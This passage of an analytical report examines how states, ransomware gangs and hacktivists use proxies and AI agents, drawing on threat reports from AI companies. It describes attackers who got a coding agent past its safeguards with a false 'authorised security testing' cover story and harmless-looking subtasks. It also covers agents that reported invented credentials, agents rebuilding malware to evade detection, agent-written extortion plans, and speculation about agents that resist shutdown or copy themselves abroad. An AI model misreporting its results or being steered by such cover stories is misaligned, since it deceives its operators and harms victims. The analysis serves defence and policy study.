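The arrangement depended on money, and there wasn't enough of it. The BfV found that wages were low and stagnant, competition was intense, and stolen data was hard to sell. Nobody has established who leaked the files, but Tech Newsday's *Leaked documents may show the inside of China's hacking strategy* reports that the security company Malwarebytes thought a disgruntled employee was the likely source. If so, one underpaid person exposed the connections that the contracts were supposed to hide. The Chinese government responded by making data about government contracts a state secret, relying on fear to keep employees quiet where wages had failed to.

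North Korea watched its contractors more closely. Mannan describes Chosun Expo, a company that sold software and gambling products. According to American prosecutors, it employed a hacker involved in the $81 million theft from Bangladesh's central bank. A manager supervised the staff, and a political attaché also monitored them. Even under this surveillance, the company did harmless programming for private clients and could look like an independent business.

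### Ransomware groups and their affiliates

LockBit, a ransomware group, divided the work between affiliates and an administrator, who recruited them, maintained the software and the website where the group published stolen files, and took a share of each ransom. SecurityWeek reports that the US has charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian from Voronezh, with running LockBit and that he allegedly received more than $100 million.

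Most affiliates did much worse. *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, a statement by the National Crime Agency, the British agency that led the operation against the group, counts 194 affiliates up to February 2024. Of these, 148 built attacks and 119 negotiated with victims. Thirty-nine of the negotiators apparently never received a ransom, and the 75 affiliates who did not negotiate presumably received none either. Together they make up 114 affiliates, or 59%. The agency says that up to 114 affiliates had paid thousands to join, so the hope of money can evidently attract people despite poor odds.

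After investigators seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, its active affiliates fell from 194 to 69. According to BleepingComputer, those who left had lost trust in the group's leaders. LockBit kept going, but with less capable affiliates and fewer attacks.

Family ties to Russian intelligence protected Evil Corp, a Moscow gang that extorted at least 300 million dollars. The National Crime Agency's *Evil Corp* (2024) describes a family business whose leader, Maksim Yakubets, was also its main contact with Russian officials. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, had been a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Before 2019, Russian intelligence services assigned the gang attacks and spying operations against NATO allies. When the US imposed financial sanctions and charged Yakubets in December 2019, Benderskiy arranged security for senior members and made sure the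 Russian authorities did not pursue them.

The protection worked at home, but it didn't keep the gang together. Yakubets had already fallen out with another leading member, Igor Turashev, and the sanctions made the quarrel worse. Members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements. Some of those who remained later turned to other groups' ransomware, including Yakubets's deputy, who became a LockBit affiliate.

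Russian protection is also selective. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* describes Russia moving from passively tolerating cybercriminals towards actively managing them. In October 2024, about a week after Western authorities acted against the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex and the payment system UAPS, Russian investigators announced that they had arrested nearly 100 people connected with the two services, through which ransomware gangs had allegedly laundered money. But Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four alleged members of the Trickbot gang whom Germany had added to Europe's most-wanted list. It infers that the government shields criminals who are useful to its intelligence services and gives up those who are not. Some leaked chats support this, though Recorded Future treats the arrests as indicators, not proof, of what the Russian government wants.

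### A volunteer force: the IT Army of Ukraine

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine's digital minister Mykhailo Fedorov publicly asked volunteers to join what became the IT Army of Ukraine. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) summarises earlier research on how it worked. Administrators posted target websites on the messaging app Telegram two or three times a week, and volunteers flooded them with traffic using free downloadable tools. A separate in-house team probably had links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services.

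The channel reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks, but that number doesn't show how many people carried out attacks or kept doing so. The targets included the Moscow Stock Exchange and Russian banks, but also online pharmacies and food delivery services.

This arrangement is closest to orchestration. The administrators chose the targets, while the volunteers supplied their own computers and time. A minister had publicly called for the force, so Ukraine could hardly deny having done so, but it could still deny directing particular attacks. Almost the only thing holding the force together was a shared cause, which attracted people quickly but put no obligation on them. Volunteers who got bored could close the app, and those who went too far were hard to discipline. In 2023 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime, but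 nobody can enforce them on the volunteers.

### People hired for a single act of sabotage

The loosest arrangement may last only a few days. A handler who may work for a foreign intelligence service contacts a stranger through a messaging app, offers a fee for one job, such as setting a fire, and then disappears. Any government behind the handler can deny involvement, because the recruit may not know which government it is, or even that one is involved.

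No official body seems to have published a count of people hired this way in Europe. The nearest figure is the Associated Press's count of at least 145 Russian incidents across Europe since 2022, cited in *Foreign Hybrid Threats in the EU* (2026) by ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and foreign interference. The incidents include arson, sabotage, drone incursions and assassinations. Professional officers presumably carried out some of them, so the figure can't show how many people were recruited.

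Europol's *EU SOCTA 2025*, the EU police agency's assessment of organised crime, describes the same pattern among established criminal networks. They increasingly act as proxies in "hybrid threats", hostile acts that stop short of open war. Money remains their main motive, even when their acts serve a foreign government. Europol lists sabotage, theft of information, disinformation and cyberattacks among these acts, according to Professional Security's *Europol threat assessment*. A University of Luxembourg summary adds that criminals get access to advanced resources as well as money. If those resources came to include capable AI agents, a government could reward a gang with the use of one, the transfer Dubber and Lazar warned against.

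Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, told Euronews (2025) that cybercriminals work for a state during the day and for their own profit at night. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, argues that Russia benefits from the disorder of many overlapping proxies because it confuses investigators about who did what. *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that Europol's newer cybercrime assessment again found state-sponsored threats closely linked with criminals who can act as proxies.

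Europol also predicted in 2025 that fully autonomous AI could lead to "entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of “Shadow Alliance” Between States and Criminals*. This prediction deserves much less weight than the agency's findings about criminals who already work for governments. It also raises the question of why anyone would join such a network.

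### An AI agent as tool, contractor, affiliate or employer

A hacker who uses an AI agent as a tool doesn't have to win its loyalty or worry that it will leak his files over low wages. The company that supplies the model can still cut him off, but losing one supplier need not stop him. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reports a case from the security company TrendAI in which a hacker used an American AI service to steal passwords and explore a network, then switched to a Chinese one when the first stopped working reliably. TrendAI also found that people were still directing the Russian campaigns that used AI, so the evidence there shows agents being used as tools, not yet as independent contractors.

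A government loses some deniability if its own officers run an agent as a tool, because it no longer has a separate company to blame. It could claim that the agent acted on its own, but investigators could refute this if they found the instructions, much as i-Soon's contracts contradicted its public image.

As a contractor, an agent would receive a broad task and work on it for weeks. Mannan writes that governments control human contractors by vetting, monitoring and punishing them, and by hiring several so that they compete. Vetting might become easier, because a ministry can test copies of an agent repeatedly before using it, though the tests may not include the situation in which it fails. Monitoring could also improve, since the software around the model can record every action. i-Soon's staff could make deals in private chats, which would be harder for an agent that works entirely through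 the ministry's software.

Neither a government's punishments nor a gang leader's threats would deter AI agents. Switching an agent off stops that copy but does not frighten the others, unless their training has produced something that works like a wish to keep running. Even then, the government would be relying on a trait that could also make the agents resist shutdown.

Competition between contractors would also work differently with AI agents, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three human contractors has an independent 10% chance of exceeding its orders. The chance that at least one does is about 27% (1 − 0.9³), but the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. Three copies of one agent with identical instructions might behave almost identically, so both figures could be close to 10%. Agents would then exceed their orders on fewer occasions, but when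 they did, the government would have no obedient agent to turn to.

The affiliate model suits agents less well. A share of the ransom would motivate an agent only if its goal required money. An agent would also have difficulty joining a group because it has no criminal record or longtime associates to vouch for it, and Recorded Future found that groups had tightened their vetting of affiliates under police pressure.

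A ransomware gang's leader would probably prefer to run an AI agent himself, with as many copies as he could afford, rather than recruit affiliates. LockBit recruited 194 affiliates, and 46 of them never built an attack. With copies, the leader would also not have to share the ransoms. But affiliates paid to join, used their own time and risked arrest, whereas he would have to pay for the copies' computing and might lose control of them. If he could not trust the agent, he might prefer to rent it to affiliates, as LockBit rented out its software, so that they would bear that risk.

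Of the roles an AI agent could take, employer would require the least change to existing practice. A recruit who sets a fire for a stranger on a messaging app has never met his boss, and he won't necessarily notice if the boss is a program. The hired workers in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* are in this position. An agent can still motivate recruits with money, as long as it can pay, and perhaps with a shared cause, since a program can write a political appeal. It mostly can't offer protection because, unlike Benderskiy, it can't make a police force look away. It could use fear only if it had something to threaten the recruit with, such as messages in which he had agreed to commit a crime.

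Short jobs also make weak bonds less of a problem, because a recruit doing one job doesn't need to be loyal. But either side can easily cheat, since the recruit may keep an advance and do nothing, and the agent may never pay. An agent that needed someone to look after a machine for a year would need a much stronger bond, and the sabotage cases give no reason to think small payments to strangers would create one.

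Russia's treatment of ransomware gangs suggests how a government might come to tolerate an AI agent that nobody directs. The government might leave the agent alone while it attacked foreigners, and act when it became an embarrassment or attacked victims at home. This works with criminals because the police know where they live. Seizing one server would not remove an agent that had copied itself abroad, so the government could be unable to stop an agent it had earlier tolerated.

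International law offers a partial remedy. A state is responsible for proxies that act on its instructions or under its control, but Mannan notes that the standard of proof for such control is high. An alternative is the duty of due diligence, which the International Court of Justice described in 1949 as a state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. On its face, the duty would cover a government that knew an agent was attacking foreign hospitals from a server in its territory and did nothing. But governments disagree about how much the duty requires in cyberspace, and the victims would still have to show that the government knew about the attack.

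### When launching an agent counts as taking part in a war

The IT Army's volunteers raise a different legal question, because they are civilians attacking one side in a war. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A volunteer who counts as a direct participant may therefore become a lawful military target for that time. (Someone who doesn't count may still face prosecution for hacking under ordinary criminal law.)

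Saito and colleagues ask how this rule applies to a civilian who launches an AI agent and then leaves it alone. They use guidance that the ICRC published in 2009, which sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- Threshold of harm. The act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- Direct causation. There is a close enough causal link between the act and the harm.
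- Belligerent nexus. The purpose of the act is to support one side against another.

Their paper assumes the first and third conditions are met and examines the second. An act can meet it by causing the harm in one causal step, as firing a gun does. Distance and delay don't matter, so laying a mine counts even if the mine explodes a month later. An act can also meet it by being an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that directly causes the harm. In a drone strike, this includes flying the drone, marking the target and relaying orders, as well as firing.

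The guidance does not count acts that merely build up a side's capacity, such as making or financing weapons, as direct participation. The classification does not depend on whether the harm would have happened without the act. Making weapons can be indispensable to an attack and still count as indirect participation, while a lookout at an ambush participates directly even if the attackers could have managed without him.

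Saito and colleagues apply the condition to three cases. In the first, an IT Army volunteer uses a chatbot to help write an attack program, then chooses the target and launches the attack himself. In the second, a hacktivist approves each step that his agent proposes. Both people take a direct part because they still make the decisions that cause the harm. In the third, a hacktivist tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics company, then leaves them to run on their own. Over hours or days, the agents choose which machines to attack and how. Saito and colleagues note that nobody has documented hacktivists using such a system in the war in Ukraine.

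Saito and colleagues argue that the third hacktivist meets neither version of the condition. Many steps separate his act from the harm, and the agents chose those steps after he left. He is also not part of a coordinated operation in the guidance's sense, because no other humans took part and the details of the operation did not exist when he acted. By default he falls into the same category as a weapons manufacturer, although he deliberately attacked a military target. Saito and colleagues regard this as a failure of the rules, since the doctrine exists to identify civilians who personally join the fighting. It is also unclear when his participation would begin and end, because he only launched the agents.

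They then propose measuring how much of an operation the person fixes at the start, which they call "goal-specification granularity".

| Level | What the person specifies | What the system chooses | Can the existing rules classify the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and every step | Nothing of importance | Yes |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The particular technique | Yes |
| 3 | Target | Method | With some difficulty |
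| 4 | A range of possible targets | Targets within that range, and methods | With some difficulty |
| 5 | Only an objective | Targets, methods and steps | No |

This differs from Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy, which are based on the user's role while an agent works. Here, the same agent can run at any of the five levels, depending on its instructions. A person might also specify only an objective but still approve every step, as the second hacktivist nearly does.

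The obvious objection is that a mine or a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, also acts after its owner has gone. Saito and colleagues reply that the owner has already fixed the rule it follows, whereas agents work out their own plan from what they find. That difference is real but may not support their conclusion. A weapons manufacturer is reasonably treated as an indirect participant because somebody else later decides to use the weapon. Nobody else decides anything after the hacktivist launches his agents, so a court could reasonably treat the launch as the last human step and therefore as direct participation. The guidance also has less authority than a treaty, and governments could interpret the rule differently.

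The third case doesn't fit the scale neatly either. The paper places it at Level 5, where the hacktivist states only an objective, but he also names the company whose network the agents should attack. That is arguably Level 4, where the existing categories still work, according to the paper. A small change in wording could move a person into a different legal category, so civilians might be encouraged to give agents vaguer instructions to try to keep their protection.

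The law is easier to apply when an AI agent hires a person. Saito and colleagues briefly consider an AI system that persuades or misleads a civilian into causing harm, and conclude that the causal link remains direct because a person still performs the act. The harder question is then the person's purpose. Someone who burns down a depot for a fee, without knowing that the job serves one side in a war, may not meet the third condition, which concerns support for one side against another.

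To make their levels usable, Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting agents log the level of each deployment. They concede that companies have little commercial reason to do this and might expose themselves to legal liability. They also concede that a determined user could split a vague goal into instructions that looked specific. Hacktivists like those in the third case would probably run the software on their own computers, where no company keeps a log.

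## AI companies' reports on state-backed users

Some companies that host AI models publish threat-intelligence reports about attackers they have observed in their records of customers' requests. These reports offer the most detailed public evidence of how government operators use AI agents. But the companies are describing misuse of their own products, and outsiders can seldom check the records.

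### From an account to a report

Someone who uses a hosted model sends every request to the company's computers. Unless the contract forbids keeping such data, the company can see the request, the model's answer and any commands the model issued, along with the payment details and network address behind the account. Software called classifiers scans this traffic and flags or blocks text that looks like forbidden use. Investigators then check what else the account did, search for other accounts that share its addresses or habits, and decide which accounts to ban. The company may also warn victims, other companies and the authorities, and publish a report.

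Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The work was to take place at a military research institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and that disguised where its traffic came from. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped to take down the network behind them and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator was back within days.

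Some investigations start with an outside tip rather than a classifier alert. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing daily radio propaganda for Russia in the Central African Republic.

AI companies often rely on what users reveal to work out who is behind an account. The users of three Iranian accounts hid their location with foreign phone numbers but named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Other users reveal less, and Anthropic states how confident it is in its conclusions. For example, it has low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security, rather than the security service itself, ran an operation to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

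The software also fails to catch some misuse. Claude refused to help a user connected with the Chinese police write a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to be put under "control". A ban may also have little effect once a government has the tool it wanted. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a phone surveillance system designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not affect it.

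### GTG-1002

Anthropic gives each group it catches a number prefixed with GTG, short for Generative Threat Group. In November 2025 it described GTG-1002, and said it had high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the announcement, quoted by the Brussels university VUB, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the attackers had used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves".

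The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Its operators built an agent framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told the model it was working for a security firm testing defences, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that agents did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as scouting networks, looking for weaknesses, trying stolen credentials and sorting data.

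People chose the organisations to target and then stepped in at perhaps four to six points in a campaign. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. The percentage therefore measures how much of the work agents did, not how much they controlled. If an intrusion takes 1,000 steps and a person carries out 150 of them, agents have done 85% of the work. But if those 150 steps include choosing the victim and deciding what to steal, the person has made nearly every decision his government might have to answer for.

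The agents also overstated their findings and sometimes invented them. They reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as discoveries. The operators therefore had to check the results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Critics responded within days. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses and file signatures) that let other defenders look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to comply so readily when everyone else often gets refusals or misleading answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

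Beaumont's objection matters most, because without such traces nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the number of targets or the link to China. Tentler's doubt is reasonable, but the errors Anthropic reported make its account more believable, because other users complain about the same faults. LeCun's charge concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't bear on whether the attack happened. It is still a reason to read the 80–90% figure with care, because Anthropic supplied the model, did the measuring itself and has published no method that others could use to repeat it.

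The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the agents made thousands of requests per second, changing it to thousands of requests, often several per second. Its September 2026 report partly addresses Beaumont's objection by listing technical traces for several groups. The report also attributes the November 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, which is more cautious than the original wording.

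### GTG-20006 and malware that agents rebuild

Anthropic has better evidence of a government link for GTG-20006. The targets and methods fit Russian state espionage, one operator speaks Russian, and Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments place in Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In July 2026, Microsoft had also published an account of one of GTG-20006's methods, an attack through hotel WiFi.

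The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi and used them to reach guests such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

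GTG-20006 used agents at every stage, but their most unusual job was to rework its malicious software after security products detected it. These products recognise many harmful programs by features known from earlier ones. A spying group would normally use a program until defenders learned to recognise it, and would then need skilled people to write another. GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products detected its programs, and changed and rebuilt any detected programs until the products no longer detected them.

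Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden of each new detection back to the defenders, though it says only that attackers can stay ahead this way "at least in theory". It gives no figures for how often the rebuilding succeeded or how long it took. The method works mainly against detection that relies on known features of a program. A defender can still notice somebody copying an entire mailbox at three in the morning without recognising the program being used.

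People still made every targeting decision and rewrote the agents' instructions when the work needed refining. Some scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied victims' cloud files with no human involvement. These jobs resemble an office's overnight backup more than an agent with its own aims.

It is also unclear how much Midnight Blizzard gained from using Claude. Anthropic assesses uplift, the additional harm that AI makes possible, by speed, scale and depth. The group was stealing diplomatic email long before AI agents existed. Measuring its gain would require knowing how many people it used to need for such a campaign, but Anthropic only has records of what the group did with Claude.

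### GTG-10007 and the label "state-backed"

The evidence that a government was involved is much weaker for GTG-10007. Anthropic describes a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive hacking.

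The operators had set up a lead agent that divided scouting and break-in work among many others. Their framework saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could continue from the last. Some agents searched network equipment for weaknesses that its makers didn't know about, and one such search found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule and downloaded public material, including US military contract notices, for other software to score and summarise in the style of an intelligence report. Some of this work went on while the operators were away.

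The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took student data from an education technology company and reached a retailer's internal systems. Its members broke into networks manually only when the victims were inside China. However, the group also obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic doesn't explain how, but the automated part of the operation may have collected them.

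The group's domestic victims make "state-backed" a doubtful label, and Anthropic names no agency, client or payment. Its main evidence is that the group collected material Chinese intelligence would want, but a student hoping to impress a security company that sells to an intelligence service would want the same material.

The group may have been a contractor that scouted foreign networks for an official client and stole from Chinese companies for itself, much as i-Soon's staff took data that nobody had ordered. It may have been students practising on targets they found easy to reach. Some of the Chinese companies may instead have agreed to a security test, although a test would not normally involve taking students' personal data in bulk.

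Tolerance is the least likely form of state backing, since hackers who rob Chinese companies give the Chinese police a reason to arrest them. The Chinese state may have employed the group or hired it on contract, but the published evidence supports only the claim that the group's foreign interests matched the state's.

If GTG-10007 worked for a ministry, the case is evidence of what governments do with agents, but if it was a few students and their friends, it shows that people without government backing can now run a programme that looks from outside like a government's. Anthropic concludes from its cases that an attacker's sophistication no longer indicates who the attacker is. By that reasoning, GTG-10007's sophistication shouldn't count as evidence that a state was behind it.

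### A Chinese influence campaign that didn't need ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the clearest view of how a well-staffed government office uses a model. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused.

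The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", an effort to silence critics in China and abroad that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. Tactics included reporting dissidents' social media accounts for invented offences, forging documents and impersonating US officials. The reports also suggested that the campaign against the prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The staff ran models, especially Chinese ones, on their own machines.

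OpenAI searched the internet and found activity consistent with some of the tactics, which gives the account some outside support. However, the numbers come from the progress reports of officials, who have an interest in making their work look large and successful. OpenAI's findings show that a refusal by one company's model is a minor inconvenience to an organisation with hundreds of employees and other models to use, and they include no evidence that this refusal prevented anything.

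In the part of the campaign that OpenAI could see, ChatGPT edited documents for people who planned, posted and reported to their superiors, and no agent acted autonomously. This is the least dramatic of the state cases, but it may be the most typical, because Anthropic says it selected its own cases for being notable and novel.

### Google on Iranian, North Korean and Chinese groups

Google can observe the users of its Gemini model and also owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for the victims, so it sometimes has evidence from both sides of an attack. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's regular report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described a shift from early experiments to AI use on an industrial scale. The September and November editions added findings on groups from three countries.

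The Iranian group APT42, which Google now calls CALANQUE ION, had mostly used models to gather public information and write deceptive emails. According to ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli report on the September findings, the group apparently has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, now also uses models to develop attack infrastructure, and has tried to take apart the licensing systems of commercial software. Iranian propagandists had models write detailed instructions for image generators, specifying even lighting and skin texture, to produce convincing photographs of people who don't exist. Google blocked the accounts involved.

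Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports from the November edition that a suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, attacked cryptocurrency platforms in the US and Europe. The group tampered with the settings of victims' AI programming assistants so that starting the assistant also installed a hidden way into the computer. This is closer to booby-trapping an agent than to hijacking it, since the attackers didn't need the assistant to do any further work. Google also linked North Korea to AI-made false identities aimed at cryptocurrency companies, according to am730's *Google威脅情報報告*.

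The findings on Chinese groups are the most varied. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes a group called BASIN CASTLE that consulted models throughout its operations, from researching targets to solving problems during a break-in. am730 notes that other China-linked attackers used models to turn stolen data into intelligence reports. This saves analysts' work, a less visible part of espionage that limits how much stolen material an intelligence service can use.

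Two more Chinese groups tried to build automated attack systems. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that one used Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about what to do and act. Google disabled the group's accounts and other resources while it was still trying to build the framework. The other group switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex for help with its attack software and deceptive emails. When a user spreads work across companies like this, each company sees only part of it, so there may be no single company report that describes the whole operation.

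A group that Google calls UNC6508 goes further in avoiding the AI companies. It steals research, including AI research, from universities, medical institutions and defence organisations in North America. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the group broke into cloud systems and hosted a model there. The model was open-source, according to ynet. Because it ran on the victim's systems, the victim paid for the computing and no AI company could monitor the requests. Google could report on the group only because it had evidence other than a user's account.

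In September, Google had "not yet observed" anyone using a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, according to Help Net Security. Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its November report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, mainly because Google had found a system on an exposed server that looked for weaknesses and exploited them with no person involved. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* describes the system's apparent targets as French media, entertainment and education websites, and mentions a comment in Russian in its settings. Neither detail ties it to a government. In a separate case, an attacker used an open-source agent framework against the US aerospace sector, which would interest a foreign intelligence service, but the press accounts don't identify that attacker either.

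Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Counting from 16 November, that means between February and May 2027. The forecast extends a trend that Google has documented, but Google also sells defences against such attacks. State groups have a reason to wait, because Google's own evidence shows that the current frameworks work quickly and leave many recognisable traces. Those traces would matter a great deal to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years, though perhaps not to a criminal who moves on within hours.

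### A drone swarm designed to choose its own targets

In the operations described so far, a person decided whom to attack, or at least which kind of organisation. One weapons project that Anthropic stopped would have left part of that decision to software. From mid-May 2026, a group in Russia used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of small drones that fly into their targets and explode. The group called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim".

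A small language model on board each drone would have decided whether to attack, observe or return to base. The design let it select targets, including people, and order the explosion without human approval. The group trained a separate image-recognition system on Ukrainian combat footage to tell enemies from friends. It tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that any drone flew.

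People would still have set the area and the categories of target, so the drones would have chosen within limits, much like the agents at Level 4 on Saito and colleagues' scale. A commander could not have known beforehand which person a drone would kill, and could not have overruled its choice. An operator who steals email, by contrast, can review what his agents have collected and drop a target.

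Anthropic concluded that the group was a small freelance team and not part of the Russian state. The group used eight of its nine accounts for ordinary freelance work. Its members claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and two state funding bodies, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. If the claim is true, the state was paying for a weapon that would act on its own once launched, but still as part of the state's war. If it is false, the members may have hoped that such a design would attract the money.

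### Who chose the targets

The cases differ a good deal in how much people left to the agents.

| Case | Work left to AI | Decisions people kept | Link to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 80–90% of tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Targets, break-ins, use of credentials, data to take | Suspected Chinese state sponsorship |
| GTG-20006 | Rebuilding malware, deceptive emails, sorting stolen data | Each target, changes to the agents' instructions | Consistent with Russian state espionage |
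| GTG-10007 | Finding weaknesses, scouting, scheduled collection | Sectors to scout, hands-on intrusions | Interests match China's, no sponsor named |
| "Cyber special operations" | Editing reports | All of them, in the part OpenAI saw | User associated with Chinese law enforcement |
| Drone swarm (never fielded) | Choosing and attacking individual targets | Area and categories of target | Claimed funding, unverified |

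State-backed operators have so far used agents as tools and chosen the targets themselves, or at least the kind of target. Anthropic similarly concludes that attackers using its models, not only state-backed ones, stay heavily involved in selecting targets and reviewing results. GTG-10007's operators left more of the choice to their agents. They gave their scouting agents a list of sectors, and each round of findings added new targets for the next. The agents could examine an organisation without anyone's approval, although people apparently still decided where to break in.

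A person can choose an AI agent's targets without supervising it closely. An official who wants a particular ministry's email has no reason to let an agent choose a different target, however capable the agent becomes. Criminals have more reason to delegate the choice because, more often than spies, they will accept any of a thousand victims. Close supervision doesn't limit the damage, though. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious break-ins it found came from operations in which a person directed every step.

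None of these cases involves a government that supplies or shelters an agent it doesn't direct. The drones would have been carrying out a mission someone had given them. The closest case is GTG-10007's scheduled collection, which continued while the agents' owners were away, but the agents were still gathering what the owners had asked for.

A company might notice a government supporting a rogue agent if the agent used the company's model, because someone would keep paying for the account while no one gave the agent instructions. But unattended agents with ordinary owners look the same, so investigators would have to find out whether anyone still collected the results. The company couldn't make this check if the government hosted the agent's model itself, as UNC6508 hosted the model it used.

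## AI companies' reports on criminals and hacktivists

Criminals and hacktivists appear in the same reports as state-backed groups, and by 2026 some were using agents in much the same way. They are easier to notice than spies because extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, and hacktivists who want to expose people have to publish something.

### An extortion campaign run with a coding agent

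Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) gives an early detailed account of a criminal using Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic labels the campaign GTG-2002 and thinks it may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions and a defence contractor. The victims had little in common because the criminal used Claude Code to scan thousands of devices on the internet for weaknesses and attacked whichever organisations were easy to attack.

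The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions. It contained preferred methods, rules for ranking targets and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic describes this file as only a guide. The agent still worked out how to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the threats.

This criminal had the victims' files copied, without locking them as ransomware gangs usually do. The agent then used the victims' financial records to set demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000. It wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's financial figures and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. For each victim it also drew up a "profit plan" comparing blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing people named in the files, such as donors.

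Extortion like this normally takes several people, but Anthropic concluded that one operator with an agent can have the impact of a whole criminal team. It also wrote that the agent made both strategic and tactical decisions. That may overstate the agent's role, because the criminal had already chosen extortion and could accept, change or ignore the agent's plans. Anthropic doesn't report how often the criminal did each of these, or whether any victim paid. It published simulated versions of the ransom notes and plans, so outsiders can't judge how good the originals were.

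### GTG-50014 and the ShinyHunters name

A year later Anthropic described several groups of criminals that it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding money not to leak it. Anthropic tracks them together as GTG-50014. Each group used its own tools and methods, but their attacks followed the same pattern. Most began with a stolen password or key. The attackers tested which credentials worked, used one to get others and headed for the customer database. Then they sold the data or demanded money for it. If the victim supplied software to other companies, they often went after those companies' data too.

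The affiliates specialised. A French speaker who used the alias "frkoo" concentrated on collecting credentials. Frkoo used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside by mistake. Software then tested these credentials and sent the working ones to a Telegram group. Most of the break-ins that Anthropic attributes to frkoo began with these credentials or others stolen from programmers. Frkoo also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards.

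Another affiliate seems to have specialised in supply-chain theft, which means breaking into one company to reach its customers. The affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. In another theft, it took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let the holder into an account without a password. Agents did nearly all of this work.

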